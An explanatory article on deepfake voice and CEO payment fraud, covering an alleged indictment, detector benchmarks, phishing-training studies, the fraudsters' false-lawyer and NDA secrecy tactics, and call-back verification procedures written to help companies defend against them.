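How much this matters depends on the company. If a business's owner may approve any payment personally, confirming that the owner is on the line mostly settles whether a payment is authorized, so a copied voice is more dangerous there. Banks and hospital systems normally divide the authority to pay among several people, so the chief executive's voice should count for much less. Yet Brinsa observes that the deception worked on the targeted employee at both banks in the case. The indictment doesn't say why the New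 York bank's back office stopped the transfer, so we can't assume that anyone there doubted a voice.

### Calls as a filter, and the hope of better detection

Checking a payment request by phone is still useful because most fraudsters do not use voice-conversion software. In the Gartner survey, 79% of security chiefs reported an incident of email phishing or business email compromise, almost twice the share that reported a deepfake on an audio call. Craig Porter, an analyst at Gartner, expects most attacks to keep relying on stolen credentials, weak account recovery and other "familiar technical methods". A company that refuses to act on an emailed payment request until somebody has spoken to the executive will stop every fraudster who can only write emails, so it would be worse off if it dropped that check because voices can be cloned.

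This is right, and people can keep the habit of calling while accepting that a successful call isn't sufficient proof. But calls will probably become less useful as a filter as cloning gets cheaper, because they only keep out people without the tool. Calls can also help the attacker. Page cites a finding in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches that attacks combining fake text messages with voice calls succeeded 40% more often than traditional email phishing. The figure isn't specific to AI, but it suggests that a voice, real or copied, makes people more willing to comply, which is a reason to be wary of any call that the other side starts.

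The other hope is software that detects fakes people miss, but results so far are mixed. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, and ran existing detectors on them. They scored each detector by how reliably it ranked fakes as more suspicious than real recordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the scores of the leading open-source detectors fell by 50% on video and 48% on audio, which would bring a nearly perfect score close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

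The drop happens because a detector learns the traces that known tools leave, and a new tool leaves different ones. Detectors can learn those too, so the 2024 results don't show that detection is hopeless, and current products may be considerably better. But detector makers have to keep catching up with new tools, and a fraudster can test a clone against a commercial detector before using it.

Detectors are also less useful when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, at a company where one call in 5,000 is fake. Among 50,000 calls, it would catch nine of the ten fakes but raise about 500 false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. It would be much more useful if the company ran it only on calls that ask for money. If one in 20 of those were fake, then among 1,000 calls it would catch 45 of the 50 fakes and raise about ten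 false alarms. But employees who received the five missed fakes would then have two reasons to trust the caller, the familiar voice and the detector's result.

Only 10% of security teams report having defences built specifically for deepfakes, according to a Pindrop index cited in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026). Pindrop sells such defences and benefits if few companies appear to have them, though a low figure is believable for a new type of product. Gartner, which advises companies on what to buy, recommends that employees verify any consequential request, whether it arrives by email, voice or video. Even a perfect deepfake detector wouldn't flag an instruction from an honest executive whom someone else had deceived, because the voice would be real.

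## Warning signs that employees can be taught to notice

An employee who can't tell a cloned voice from a real one may still notice that the caller wants something strange. Martin Shelton, deputy director of digital security at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, takes this approach in *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs*, written for the foundation's weekly newsletter on 11 November. He says readers have probably seen a smaller version of this fraud, in which someone poses as a senior figure at their organisation in an email or text and asks for help with a transaction. He adds that AI has made it easier than ever to clone a voice or alter video to make the impersonation more convincing.

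He asks readers to watch for four things:

- pressure to deal with a financial request quickly;
- pressure to deal with it quietly;
- a request that departs from the way the organisation normally does things;
- contact from someone senior who would not usually get in touch.

Shelton calls the first two "huge red flags". He points out that the group allegedly asked employees to help with a "confidential" transaction, and says readers' own organisations probably don't work that way. None of the four signs depends on how the caller sounds or looks.

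In a Freedom of the Press Foundation column on 27 August, Shelton answered a reader who asked how AI was making phishing worse. He explained that attackers use language models to research targets, write personal-sounding emails in several languages and vary the wording to get past filters, but concluded that "the defenses you should personally employ haven't changed". He advised readers to keep looking for odd sender addresses, links that don't match the service, social pressure or urgency, and unexpected attachments. He also recommended two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password.

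His own figures suggest that the same defences may now protect fewer people. He cites a 2025 Microsoft report in which 54% of people clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for standard ones, though he doesn't explain how Microsoft measured this. He also cites an estimate from KnowBe4, which sells security training, that phishing attacks using AI rose by about 86% between October 2025 and March 2026. That estimate doesn't measure how often those attacks succeed. Two-factor authentication protects accounts from intruders, so it would not have stopped the alleged fraud, in which employees sent the money themselves.

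### Flaws in the copy and oddities in the request

Some warning signs are flaws in the audio or picture, such as a mouth that moves slightly wrong, a flat delivery or a delay after an unexpected question. Better software removes these flaws. Other signs are oddities in the request, which remain however good the imitation is, because the fraudster still has to get the money. VerSprite's *Deepfake Attacks* draws this distinction and lists several odd requests: a payment split into several transfers, a reason to skip the normal approval, or a move to a new or "temporary" video platform. The Arup employee, who made 15 transfers after a video call, would have seen the split payment.

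Emotional pressure is a good reason to stop and check, but it doesn't reveal whether a voice is real. A caller can frighten someone with a perfect copy of a voice, or with no AI at all. Official advice can blur this distinction. According to *FBI renews warning on AI-generated deepfakes impersonating law enforcement*, a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, an FBI notice lists a strong sense of emotion, such as fear, among the practical indicators of a deepfake.

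Fraudsters can also make some of these signs less obvious. They can allow two days instead of two hours, and those who know the company's usual wording can copy it. It is much harder for them to avoid asking for payment to an account they control, so an unfamiliar receiving account is probably the most durable sign.

A warning sign is also less useful where honest requests often show it. Companies negotiating a takeover need secrecy, and an investment bank may handle such deals every week. A request involving a confidential acquisition might therefore seem routine at the bank, even if it would surprise the accounts department of a pet food company.

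### Applying the signs to the alleged approach

The warning signs can be mild at first, as in the email to the New York investment bank employee. Brinsa quotes its opening from the indictment: "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on." The sender asked the employee to contact an outside lawyer about setting up a "compliance call" later that day.

Secrecy is the clearest of Shelton's four signs, because a nondisclosure agreement came with the email. The same-day call added some urgency, but not much for a bank. The published accounts don't describe the employee's job in enough detail to show whether a message from the chief executive was unusual. The email did not openly ask anyone to break a rule, and the word "compliance" suggested that somebody was following the rules. The instruction to wire money was more obviously odd, but it came only after the employee had begun to treat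 the deal as real.

The usual advice to check the sender's address might not have helped either. The email arrived through an electronic signature service, and if the group used a real service, the email would have come from that service's own address.

According to the allegations, the request had several oddities from the first email, before any cloned voice was involved. Without a recording of a call, it's unclear whether an employee trained to listen for flaws would have caught any.

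### Heaton's objection to spotting the fake

Two weeks before prosecutors unsealed the indictment, Heaton (2026) argued in *Stop training staff to spot the fake* that companies were giving their employees the wrong job. Part of his reason is that the familiar flaws, which he thinks were never reliable signs of a fake, become less reliable every few months now that fakes run live.

His other reason is that an employee who refuses a payment has to treat a familiar voice or face as a fraudster's, under time pressure and with only a feeling to go on. They risk insulting the managing director if the request is genuine, and losing the money if they pay a fraudster. Heaton expects that most people will usually pay. He would rather rely on payment rules that work even against a perfect imitation.

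Heaton quotes Gartner's Craig Porter, who likewise wants training to focus less on teaching people to "spot the fake" and more on making verification normal. But the headline on Kobie's article about the same research offers readers "the tell-tale signs". Heaton's consultancy sells help with writing payment procedures, so his conclusion suits his business, but his argument about the employee's position doesn't depend on that.

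Heaton and Shelton disagree less than the title of Heaton's article suggests. Heaton's technical argument is about flaws in the imitation, while the signs in Shelton's newsletter are odd features of the request. In an earlier newsletter, *AI impersonation in the White House*, Shelton told readers to confirm a supposed boss's identity wherever they normally talk to their boss, which is close to Heaton's advice. Their audiences also differ, since Heaton writes for business owners, who can change how their company pays, and many of Shelton's readers are journalists, who can change only what they do themselves.

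Shelton and Heaton disagree over what should trigger a check. Shelton's signs work only if the employee notices something odd, whereas Heaton wants a check on every request for a payment or a change of bank details, suspicious or not. His argument about the risks of challenging a boss counts against relying on either kind of sign, since an employee who notices the secrecy still has to act on it.

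But Heaton's advice still relies partly on employees noticing warning signs. In his November article on the indictment, he tells staff to ring back about "any urgent or unusual payment request". Staff must first recognise that a request is urgent or unusual, and those are two of Shelton's signs. The October version, which covers every request to pay, avoids this problem but takes more time.

### What field studies of training found

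Researchers have mostly used simulated phishing emails to test whether training changes what employees do. Usually, an employee who clicks a link in a fake email lands on a page that explains the mistake.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. Between January and October 2023, 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds, using ten different messages. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw training that was either general or specific to the email, presented as either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

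On average, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. With all ten emails weighted equally, training lowered the click rate from just under 14% to about 12%. The choice of email made a much bigger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about vacation policy. In the control group, 11.1% clicked on a fake DocuSign message, the closest of the ten to the alleged approach, compared with about 10% in the trained groups.

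One version of the training directly tested whether it helps to teach people warning signs. It showed employees the email they had just fallen for, with the signs marked in red. That group and the other three all ended up with click rates of around 12%.

The small effect partly reflects how the programme delivered its training. Only employees who clicked saw any training, and 44% never clicked during the eight months, so the group averages include many people who had none. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of the programme as a whole, not the effect of reading a lesson carefully, which few employees did. Depending on the version, employees closed between 37% and 51% of the training pages immediately, and they completed only 24% of the sessions.

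Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who received interactive training but never completed a session. They may have learned something from it, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues found no relationship between clicking and how recently someone had taken the centre's mandatory annual course, so making training compulsory is not an obvious solution.

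Earlier results were worse. In a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, Lain and colleagues found in 2022 that voluntary training did not help and sometimes made people more susceptible. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) examined whether mandatory training works better, which they had left open. In a smaller follow-up that Ho and colleagues describe, Lain's team found that training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. If the benefit comes mostly from the reminder, a short newsletter like Shelton's might work as well as a course.

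The content of the lesson may still matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 simulated campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences and for earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that a click and the lesson after it raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

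Lessons built around an annotated copy of the email slightly increased repeat clicking. Lessons about the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email exploited largely removed this effect, as did an explicit appeal to report suspicious messages. This fits the idea that people should learn how a request pressures them and what to do next, instead of studying the flaws in one fake. But each email had its own lesson and there were only 17 campaigns, so it is hard to separate a lesson's effect from its email's.

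### From emails to calls

These experiments measured clicks on links, so their percentages don't apply directly to phone calls or payments. A click takes a second and has no obvious consequence for the employee. The alleged fraud required an employee to answer an email, take a call, speak to a supposed lawyer and send millions of dollars, with a chance to notice something wrong at every step. Even in email tests, many people stop after the first mistake. In the university campaigns, the click rate was 12.5%, but only 3% of recipients entered their login details in the campaigns that asked for them.

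Calls are also harder to resist because, as Sreedharan (2026) points out in *Deepfake Voice Calls*, a live caller expects an immediate answer, while an email leaves time to pause or ask a colleague. Sreedharan runs a security company, but the point is plausible on its own. The approaches in the New York case were also more personal than most simulated phishing. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Phishing prevention and email hygiene* uses the term "spear phishing" for messages tailored using information about the target, and an email in the name of the employee's own chief executive fits that description.

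Small improvements in individual judgement do little to protect a whole company, and this is the lesson most likely to carry over to payment fraud. Suppose a fraudster approaches ten employees, who decide independently and fall for it as often as the San Diego employees clicked. Training that lowers the individual rate from 13.8% to 12% lowers the chance that at least one is fooled only from 77% to 72%. Real payment fraud should succeed much less often, but an attacker who can keep trying still has an advantage.

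Reporting lets one employee who notices an odd request warn everyone else. In the university campaigns, employees reported only 5.6% of the emails. Those who reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. Some of them were probably more vigilant to begin with, so the figures don't prove that reporting becomes a habit. But together with the better results from lessons that asked people to report, they are a reason to teach employees what to do about a suspicious request as well as how to recognize one.

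## The false lawyer and the demand for secrecy

An employee who finds a request odd can ask a colleague about it. The alleged scheme included a second impostor, the lawyer, whose job was partly to prevent that. Heaton is the most direct about the lawyer's importance, writing in a heading that the lawyer "matters more than the deepfake". He argues that a fake boss alone can't provide a second, seemingly independent authority or a professional's reason for skipping the company's checks. Brinsa doesn't rank the two impersonations, but he comes close to the same view. He suggests that the most revealing piece of technology in the case might be a handwritten script, and he writes in his subtitle that the lawyer's best line was "a reason not to ask anyone".

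The claim is only about checking. The false chief executive got the employee to take part, and the false lawyer then made it harder to consult anyone else. No employee would have listened to the lawyer without first believing that the chief executive was behind the deal.

### The email, the agreement and the borrowed names

The secrecy in the approach to the New York investment bank began before any lawyer spoke. The email came through an electronic signature service, and office workers see such notices so often that they naturally open the document and sign it.

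The document was a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which the signer promises to keep specified information secret. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this employee signed it. Anyone who did would have committed to the deal before hearing about a payment, and might have thought that asking a colleague about it would break the contract.

Fraudsters can't enforce a promise of secrecy they obtained by pretending to be someone else. Genuine confidentiality agreements normally let a company share the information with staff and advisers who need it to carry out the deal. An agreement that stopped an accounts employee from discussing the company's own money with its finance director would be very strange, but an employee who had never seen a real one might not realise that.

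Junck, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, describe nondisclosure agreements as a regular part of these frauds. The pretext is often a secret acquisition, but can also be coming layoffs or an urgent ransom payment. They advise employees never to sign one until the company's legal team has reviewed it. This advice is particularly useful because it brings in another person at the first step, before any call, and the company's own lawyers would probably know whether it had hired the outside firm.

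The group also borrowed lawyers' identities, often from the 50 largest law firms in the world, according to Brinsa's account of the indictment. A firm of that size plausibly handles international acquisitions, and it has so many lawyers that nobody expects to have heard of a particular one. An online search can confirm that the lawyer exists, but not that the caller is that lawyer.

Other fraudsters back up their stories with similar details that pass a quick look. Junck and colleagues mention email domains that closely resemble a real firm's, fake letterheads, and telephone numbers with the right country or area code.

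### The "Lawyer Call" script

Prosecutors describe two purposes for the script Soall allegedly kept. In the statement ABC News carried, they said he used it "to make himself seem like a real attorney". Bot Mutiny reports that it also included language meant to persuade employees not to discuss the calls with colleagues. The lines Brinsa quotes would have served both purposes.

In one passage of the script, the lawyer was to explain that the company being acquired was publicly listed, so "confidentiality is a greater priority" for legal and regulatory reasons. The passage also mentioned insider trading, which means trading a company's shares while holding important information that the public doesn't have. This reasoning is sound, because news of a takeover usually moves the target's share price and some people illegally trade ahead of it. Explaining a real rule correctly makes an impostor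 sound like a lawyer, and this rule also gives the listener a reason to stay silent.

If a careful employee then asked whether anyone else had signed a non-disclosure agreement, the script told the lawyer to reply that "XYZ said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd", and that the answer was "not yet". XYZ stood for the chief executive.

An employee who asks who else knows is starting to check the story, but if the boss predicted the question, it no longer feels like a challenge. Quoting the boss also suggests that he and the lawyer have discussed this employee, which makes both the lawyer and the boss seem more real. "Not yet" implies that colleagues will hear about the deal soon, so the employee only has to keep quiet for a while. Brinsa says that even a quiet word with the person at the next desk would now feel like going around the chief executive.

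But the answer should also have been alarming. By the time a real company is ready to pay millions for an acquisition, its finance director and lawyers have normally worked on the deal for weeks. Someone in accounts would be among the last to hear of it. If nobody else has signed, either the company has left its own finance department out of the deal or there is no deal. The answer is less absurd if "anyone else" meant anyone else on the employee's team, and the quoted words allow that reading.

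If the script is authentic, it is good evidence of what the group expected employees to do, but weaker evidence of why any of them paid. No public account shows who heard these lines or how many people asked the question.

### The same method in Singapore

Police in Singapore have described very similar frauds, so the group in the New York case was not alone in using a false lawyer. Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) gives the clearest account. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp about a restructuring. A supposed partner at a law firm then phoned to stress confidentiality, and the finance director signed a nondisclosure agreement.

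The finance director joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive only after that, on 25 March. He sent more than US$499,000 the next day. He realised what had happened when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March. The police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money he had sent.

Two details support Heaton's argument. The victim agreed to secrecy before he saw any deepfake, so the agreement was already in place if the video raised doubts. He was also a finance director, the sort of person a junior employee would consult about a strange payment, but his seniority didn't help much if he couldn't consult anyone himself.

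The false lawyer can also pose as the company's own counsel. The *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*, issued in March 2025 by the Singapore Police Force, Monetary Authority of Singapore and Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes a second fraudster who does this and sends the victim a nondisclosure agreement or a letter from the board. The documents go to the victim's personal email address, where the company's filters and colleagues are unlikely to detect them. The Online Citizen's *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (2026) describes a variant in which deepfakes imitated government officials in a video conference, and a false lawyer then contacted the victim separately to ask for the money.

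By February 2026, the Singapore Police Force had counted at least 10 cases of fraudsters impersonating senior executives on WhatsApp since January 2025, with losses of at least $13.5 million, presumably in Singapore dollars. According to its *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies’ Senior Executives On WhatAapp* (2026), the fraudsters made victims sign nondisclosure agreements to stop them checking with colleagues. The victims discovered the fraud when they asked their real chief executives or supervisors, after they had sent the money.

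The fraud succeeded in these cases, at least for a few days, so they can't show how often a false lawyer fails or whether the same victims would have paid without one. Measuring the lawyer's effect would require comparing similar fraud attempts with and without a false lawyer, and nobody has published such a comparison.

### What makes a confirmation independent

A confirmation is independent if the requester supplied neither the person who confirms it nor the means of reaching that person. *The Deepfake Playbook for Counsel* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026) applies the same idea to payments, recommending that companies verify risky requests using contact information and procedures that existed before the request arrived.

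This condition exists because a confirmation is useful only if a fraudulent request would probably fail to get one. A lawyer introduced by the caller doesn't meet it, because the employee hears "yes" either way, from a real lawyer if the deal is real and from an accomplice if it is fake.

People can stage a confirmation without cloning anyone's voice. In an earlier case, a U.S. Department of Justice indictment alleged that associates of a company called GigaTrust had someone phone its lender, pose as a partner at an auditing firm and vouch for the company's accounts. They allegedly recruited another man to pose as a satisfied customer. In July 2019, one defendant emailed another links to electronic voice changers and asked whether they would work for the customer calls. If the allegations are right, the lender's apparent confirmations from an auditor and a customer both came from the company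 that wanted the loan.

An example with invented numbers shows how little such a confirmation is worth. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for secret payments, 100 of them fraudulent. A lawyer introduced by the caller confirms all of the fraudulent requests but only 95% of the genuine ones, because real lawyers are sometimes busy or raise a problem. An independent check confirms 1% of the fraudulent requests and 99% of the genuine ones.

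| Who confirms | Genuine requests confirmed | Fraudulent requests confirmed | Chance that a confirmed request is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer introduced by the caller | 855 of 900 | 100 of 100 | about 10.5% |
| Independent check | 891 of 900 | 1 of 100 | about 0.11% |

Confirmation from the introduced lawyer makes the request very slightly more suspicious, because an accomplice is more likely to confirm it than a real lawyer is. If five such advisers had to confirm separately, on the same terms, the chance of fraud among the requests that passed would rise to about 12.6%.

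A confirmation from the independent check lowers the chance of fraud to roughly a ninetieth of its starting value. The check would still be very useful if it wrongly confirmed 10% of fraudulent requests instead of 1%, because the chance of fraud after a confirmation would be about 1.1%. Rejections are also informative, since the check would reject 99 fraudulent requests and only nine genuine ones. A company that held every rejected payment for review would delay 1% of its genuine requests.

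An employee who mistakes the false lawyer for an independent check will therefore feel about as safe as in the table's second row but face the risk shown in the first. Brinsa notes that a lawyer who already knows about the deal can sound like someone "independently vouching for it". But this knowledge shows only that the caller and the lawyer have shared information, which accomplices also do.

An employee can still use the borrowed name to check the caller's identity. Heaton advises finding the law firm's number without the caller's help and ringing its switchboard. A real lawyer may refuse to discuss a client's deal with a stranger, but can say whether they made the earlier call.

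### When the deal really is secret

A critic could fairly object that this treats secrecy as suspicious when real acquisitions are secret too. An employee who tells colleagues about a planned acquisition may cause serious harm, and may even break the law. The script worked only because real acquisitions require this secrecy.

The *US v Viggiano and Forlano indictment*, from an insider-trading case, describes compliance training at a large financial institution in New York that told employees not to discuss the deals they or their colleagues were working on. An employee with that training would find the false lawyer's demand for secrecy familiar, and might stay silent out of conscientiousness.

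The fear of leaks is also reasonable, since even a real lawyer at a real firm may leak confidential information. FindLaw describes a case in which prosecutors accuse a lawyer of using access to law firms' systems to collect confidential deal files, including files on matters he wasn't working on, and passing the information to traders for kickbacks.

Listed companies in Britain have a further reason for care, because a leak can force them to announce a deal before they are ready. The EU changed its disclosure rules in June 2026, but in Britain companies must still disclose the intermediate steps of a long process such as a takeover negotiation, unless they meet the conditions for a delay, according to A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on* (2026). One of those conditions is keeping the information confidential. According to Hill Dickinson's *FCA’s spotlight on delayed disclosure of inside information*,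 the British regulator has warned that confidentiality gets harder to ensure the longer a company waits, and mergers and acquisitions were among the areas with the longest delays.

The person who approves payments can still be given inside information when the job requires it. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), restricts the disclosure of inside information but makes an exception for disclosure in the normal exercise of someone's job, which for an approver includes approving payments. Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

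The regulation also contains a procedure for giving people access to inside information. Under *Article 18 Insider lists*, a listed company, or anyone acting for it, must keep a list of everyone with such access who works for it, including outside advisers and accountants. It must update the list promptly and take all reasonable steps to get each person's written acknowledgement of their legal duties. Willkie's *Insider lists in France* says each entry must include the person's identity, the reason for listing them, and the date and time they got access.

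Admitting a payment approver to a secret deal therefore takes one more entry and one more acknowledgement. BaFin, the German financial regulator, says a company needs to inform a person of these duties only once, even if their name appears on the list several times, so adding someone who approves payments on many deals takes even less work. The approver may not need to know much about the deal. Companies often give deals code names, and someone can check that the right people approved a payment, and who owns the receiving account, without learning which company is for sale.

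The list also gives the employee a good way to test the lawyer's answer. Willkie's *Insider lists in the UK* notes that a listed company in Britain must keep its list for five years and send it to the regulator on request. A real deal covered by these rules would therefore have a written record of who else knows, so "nobody yet" would be false. The employee may have no right to see the list, but whoever keeps it can say whether the deal exists.

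These rules don't cover every company in the case. The duty to keep a list falls on companies with publicly traded securities and those acting for them, so a private buyer may have no list. Most of the victims that prosecutors itemised are in the United States, which has no general duty to keep one. But American insider-trading law also targets people who misuse confidential information, and it doesn't generally stop a company from telling an employee who needs the information for work. Any company can adopt the European procedure voluntarily.

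### Heaton's rule

Heaton says companies should counter demands for secrecy with a written rule, "Confidential never means unchecked," so that even the most sensitive deals go through normal approval. He argues that only a fraudster needs to keep the second approver out, because a genuine director can tell them about the deal.

The rule is sound for acquisitions, but the justification is too strong. An honest director sometimes needs to keep a particular approver out, for example when the company is investigating that person or secretly negotiating to sell the division they run. Fraudsters can use such reasons as a pretext. In a complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice, an investigator describes a call in December 2021 from someone posing as the general counsel, or chief lawyer, of a private equity firm. The caller told the head of a company the firm owned that the firm was investigating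 senior employees, and asked the company to fund the work. Someone calling himself Edward Molina then followed up by email, saying that the general counsel had instructed him. In an investigation like that, the usual approvers might be suspects, so leaving them out would seem sensible.

A company can deal with this by naming substitute approvers in advance, such as the head of its legal department or the director who chairs its audit committee. A director may then exclude one approver, but a substitute must still check the payment. The company has to choose the substitute itself, because a fraudulent caller would propose an accomplice.

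The rule slows honest companies somewhat, especially if a deal closes late on a Friday and the substitute is travelling. The delay should usually be short, because buyers and sellers agree in advance when and how the money will move. Genuine acquisitions rarely depend on an accounts employee sending millions the same day without warning, so the delay is justified.

A written rule also lets the employee delay the payment without having to say that they don't believe the lawyer or, in effect, the chief executive. They can agree that the deal is confidential and add that the company's approver must join the list before any money moves. A real lawyer has no reason to object. An impostor might agree too, then call back an hour later to say that the approver has joined and approved the payment, so the employee needs to hear that from the approver directly.

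## Confirming a request through a channel the caller did not supply

In a call-back, an employee confirms a request directly with the chief executive, using a number or channel the company already holds. If the employee uses a number that came with the request, a fraudster may answer.

Three of the November commentators recommend calling back to confirm a request. Brinsa and Heaton both say to use a number the company already has, and Heaton rules out any number "given in the call or email". Lewis offers a one-line tip, "hang up. Then call the boss", and thinks a landline call might have foiled the scheme.

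Lewis's version leaves out where the number should come from, which is the most important detail. The email to the New York investment bank employee named a lawyer to call. An employee who called that lawyer using contact details in the message would have reached a member of the group, despite having placed the call themselves.

### The procedure

None of the three sets out a full procedure for a payment request. It would have five steps:

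1. The employee ends the call, and doesn't let the caller transfer them to anyone else.
2. The employee looks up the requester in the company's own directory, ignoring any number in the message or in the phone's list of recent calls.
3. The employee rings that number and speaks to the requester personally.
4. The employee asks the requester to state the amount, the purpose and the payee, and compares the answers with the original request.
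5. The employee records the time, the number they dialled, where they found it and what the requester told them.

Friends Against Scams, a British awareness programme run by National Trading Standards, advises calling back from a different phone if possible, because criminals can sometimes keep the line open after the victim hangs up. When the victim then dials a new number, the same fraudster is still on the line and pretends to answer.

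In the fourth step, the employee asks the executive to supply the details of the transfer, because a busy executive who hears "Is the transfer all right?" may say yes while thinking of a different one. An executive who has never heard of the deal will say so at once. An assistant who only vaguely remembers some deal can't confirm the request in the executive's place. A checklist from Hang Seng Bank tells businesses to speak, where possible, to the person accountable for a change in payment details. The written record lets a second approver see which number the employee called.

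The company may have no number on file for a lawyer or other adviser. Heaton suggests taking one from the firm's own website or, for solicitors in England and Wales, the register of the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Soall allegedly posed mainly as lawyers from the United Kingdom, so even an American employee could probably have used that register in many of the alleged approaches. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* similarly advises suppliers who receive suspicious orders to ring the buyer's main line and confirm that the email's sender works there.

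Patrick McKenzie, host of the podcast Complex Systems, warns in the episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar* that fraudsters have often bought search advertisements under the name of a bank or other organisation to divert people looking for it. A regulator's register is therefore a safer place to find a phone number than the top search result. McKenzie also suggests asking a caller who claims to be from a bank for their name and extension, then ringing the bank's main number and asking for that person. The same method should work for a law firm.

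### Why a perfect imitation does not help

An employee who receives a call has little to judge except the caller's voice. If the employee calls back on the number in the company's records, the call normally reaches the real executive's phone, however good the impostor's copy of the voice is. To get past this check, a fraudster would have to take over the executive's number or alter the company's records, and voice-cloning software can do neither. McKenzie's version of the rule is "You can only trust communication that you initiate to well-known endpoints."

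The method can also show that a suspicious-looking request is genuine. McKenzie's guest, the software engineer Manish Goregaokar, got a call from a Los Angeles police officer who gave an email address at lapd.online. Goregaokar thought the address looked fake, and no website opened there. He called the department's front desk and was told that the address was genuine. Studying it more closely would probably have led him to conclude, wrongly, that it was fake.

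A call-back authenticates the request, but it takes separate checks to establish whether the executive may approve the payment alone and who owns the receiving account.

### What the FBI and the British authorities advise

The advice is older than the current alarm about cloned voices. On a page archived in December 2020, the FBI told people to verify payment requests in person if possible, or by calling the person. Its 2024 advice to businesses was less specific, recommending "secondary channels and/or two-factor authentication" for requests to change account information.

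The FBI gives the clearest recent version of this advice in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), which concerns impostors who send texts and AI-generated voice messages. It tells recipients to find a phone number for the person independently and call it. If someone they know contacts them from a new number or platform, it tells them to check the new details through a platform they have already confirmed.

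The same notice advises people to look for distorted hands and listen closely to tone and word choice, but it says a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Calling back is the stronger advice because it works even if the recipient notices nothing wrong.

The April 2024 version of *Phishing attacks*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to verify all important email requests using a second type of communication, such as a text message, a phone call or a conversation in person. *Business email compromise*, a sheet the NCSC produced with the National Crime Agency, repeats this advice almost word for word. Neither document specifies who should supply the phone number.

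This leaves a gap that the alleged scheme would have exploited. The group allegedly controlled both the email and the follow-up call, so an employee could sincerely believe that a second type of communication had verified the first. The Irish NCSC's *Protecting Against Business Email Compromise and Payment Fraud* (2025) describes an earlier use of this combination, in which a German manufacturer lost €40 million in 2016 after emails and phone calls in the names of its chief executive and legal counsel.

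The Irish guide also has better wording. It tells staff to verify payment changes by phone "using known contacts" and warns them not to assume a call is genuine because the voice sounds familiar. UK banks give their customers similar advice. Ulster Bank tells them to use contact details they already hold, and RBS specifies a trusted telephone number. The NCSC could fix its wording by adding a few words on where the number should come from.

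### How a call-back can fail

**A hijacked phone number** is the most direct threat. In a SIM swap, a fraudster persuades a mobile operator to move the executive's number to a SIM card the fraudster controls, so calls to the executive reach the fraudster. Spoofing, which the security company NCC Group calls "simple", changes only the number shown on an incoming call and doesn't redirect calls the employee makes. A SIM swap takes more work and cuts off the executive's mobile service, which the executive may notice. For the largest payments, a company can reduce the risk by ringing a desk phone through its own switchboard or sending someone to the executive's office.

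**A compromised messaging account** is dangerous because the contact details are correct. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were using AI-generated voice messages to build rapport before gaining access to personal accounts. They could then use those accounts to target other people, according to the American Hospital Association's (2025) summary of the warning. An employee who checks a request by messaging the chief executive's real account may therefore get a reply from the fraudster. Hang Seng Bank gives the same warning about email inboxes. Shelton advises confirming a request wherever you normally talk to your boss, but this works only if the fraudster doesn't control that channel too, so a request that arrives by message needs to be confirmed by telephone or in person.

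A call-back can also fail if the requested details then arrive through another channel. When McKenzie bought a house, he looked up the title company, which handles the closing of the sale, and called it for the payment details. The company emailed him a link to a website that showed the account number. Someone with access to his email could have replaced the link, so the call protected him less than it seemed to. Having the company read the account number over the phone would have been safer.

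If a contact list is out of date, an employee who finds a dead number may call the one in the email instead. A fraudster can also ask the company to update an executive's or supplier's phone number weeks before asking for money, so that the later call-back goes to the fraudster. RBS says call-backs should also cover suppliers' requests to change contact details. The company should ring the old number before it accepts the new one. The Irish guide recommends keeping verified contact points for suppliers up to date, and companies also need up-to-date, verified contact points for their own executives.

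Executives are often hard to reach, and fraudsters use this in their story. According to *Week 31* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, the real boss in a typical CEO fraud is supposedly unavailable by phone. The Irish guide gives the example "I'm in a meeting and can't talk". An unanswered call doesn't confirm the request, so the employee has to hold the payment or reach a deputy whom the company named in advance. Ulster Bank adds that staff should feel able to approach senior people to verify a request. Otherwise, some employees will pay because they don't want to disturb the chief executive again.

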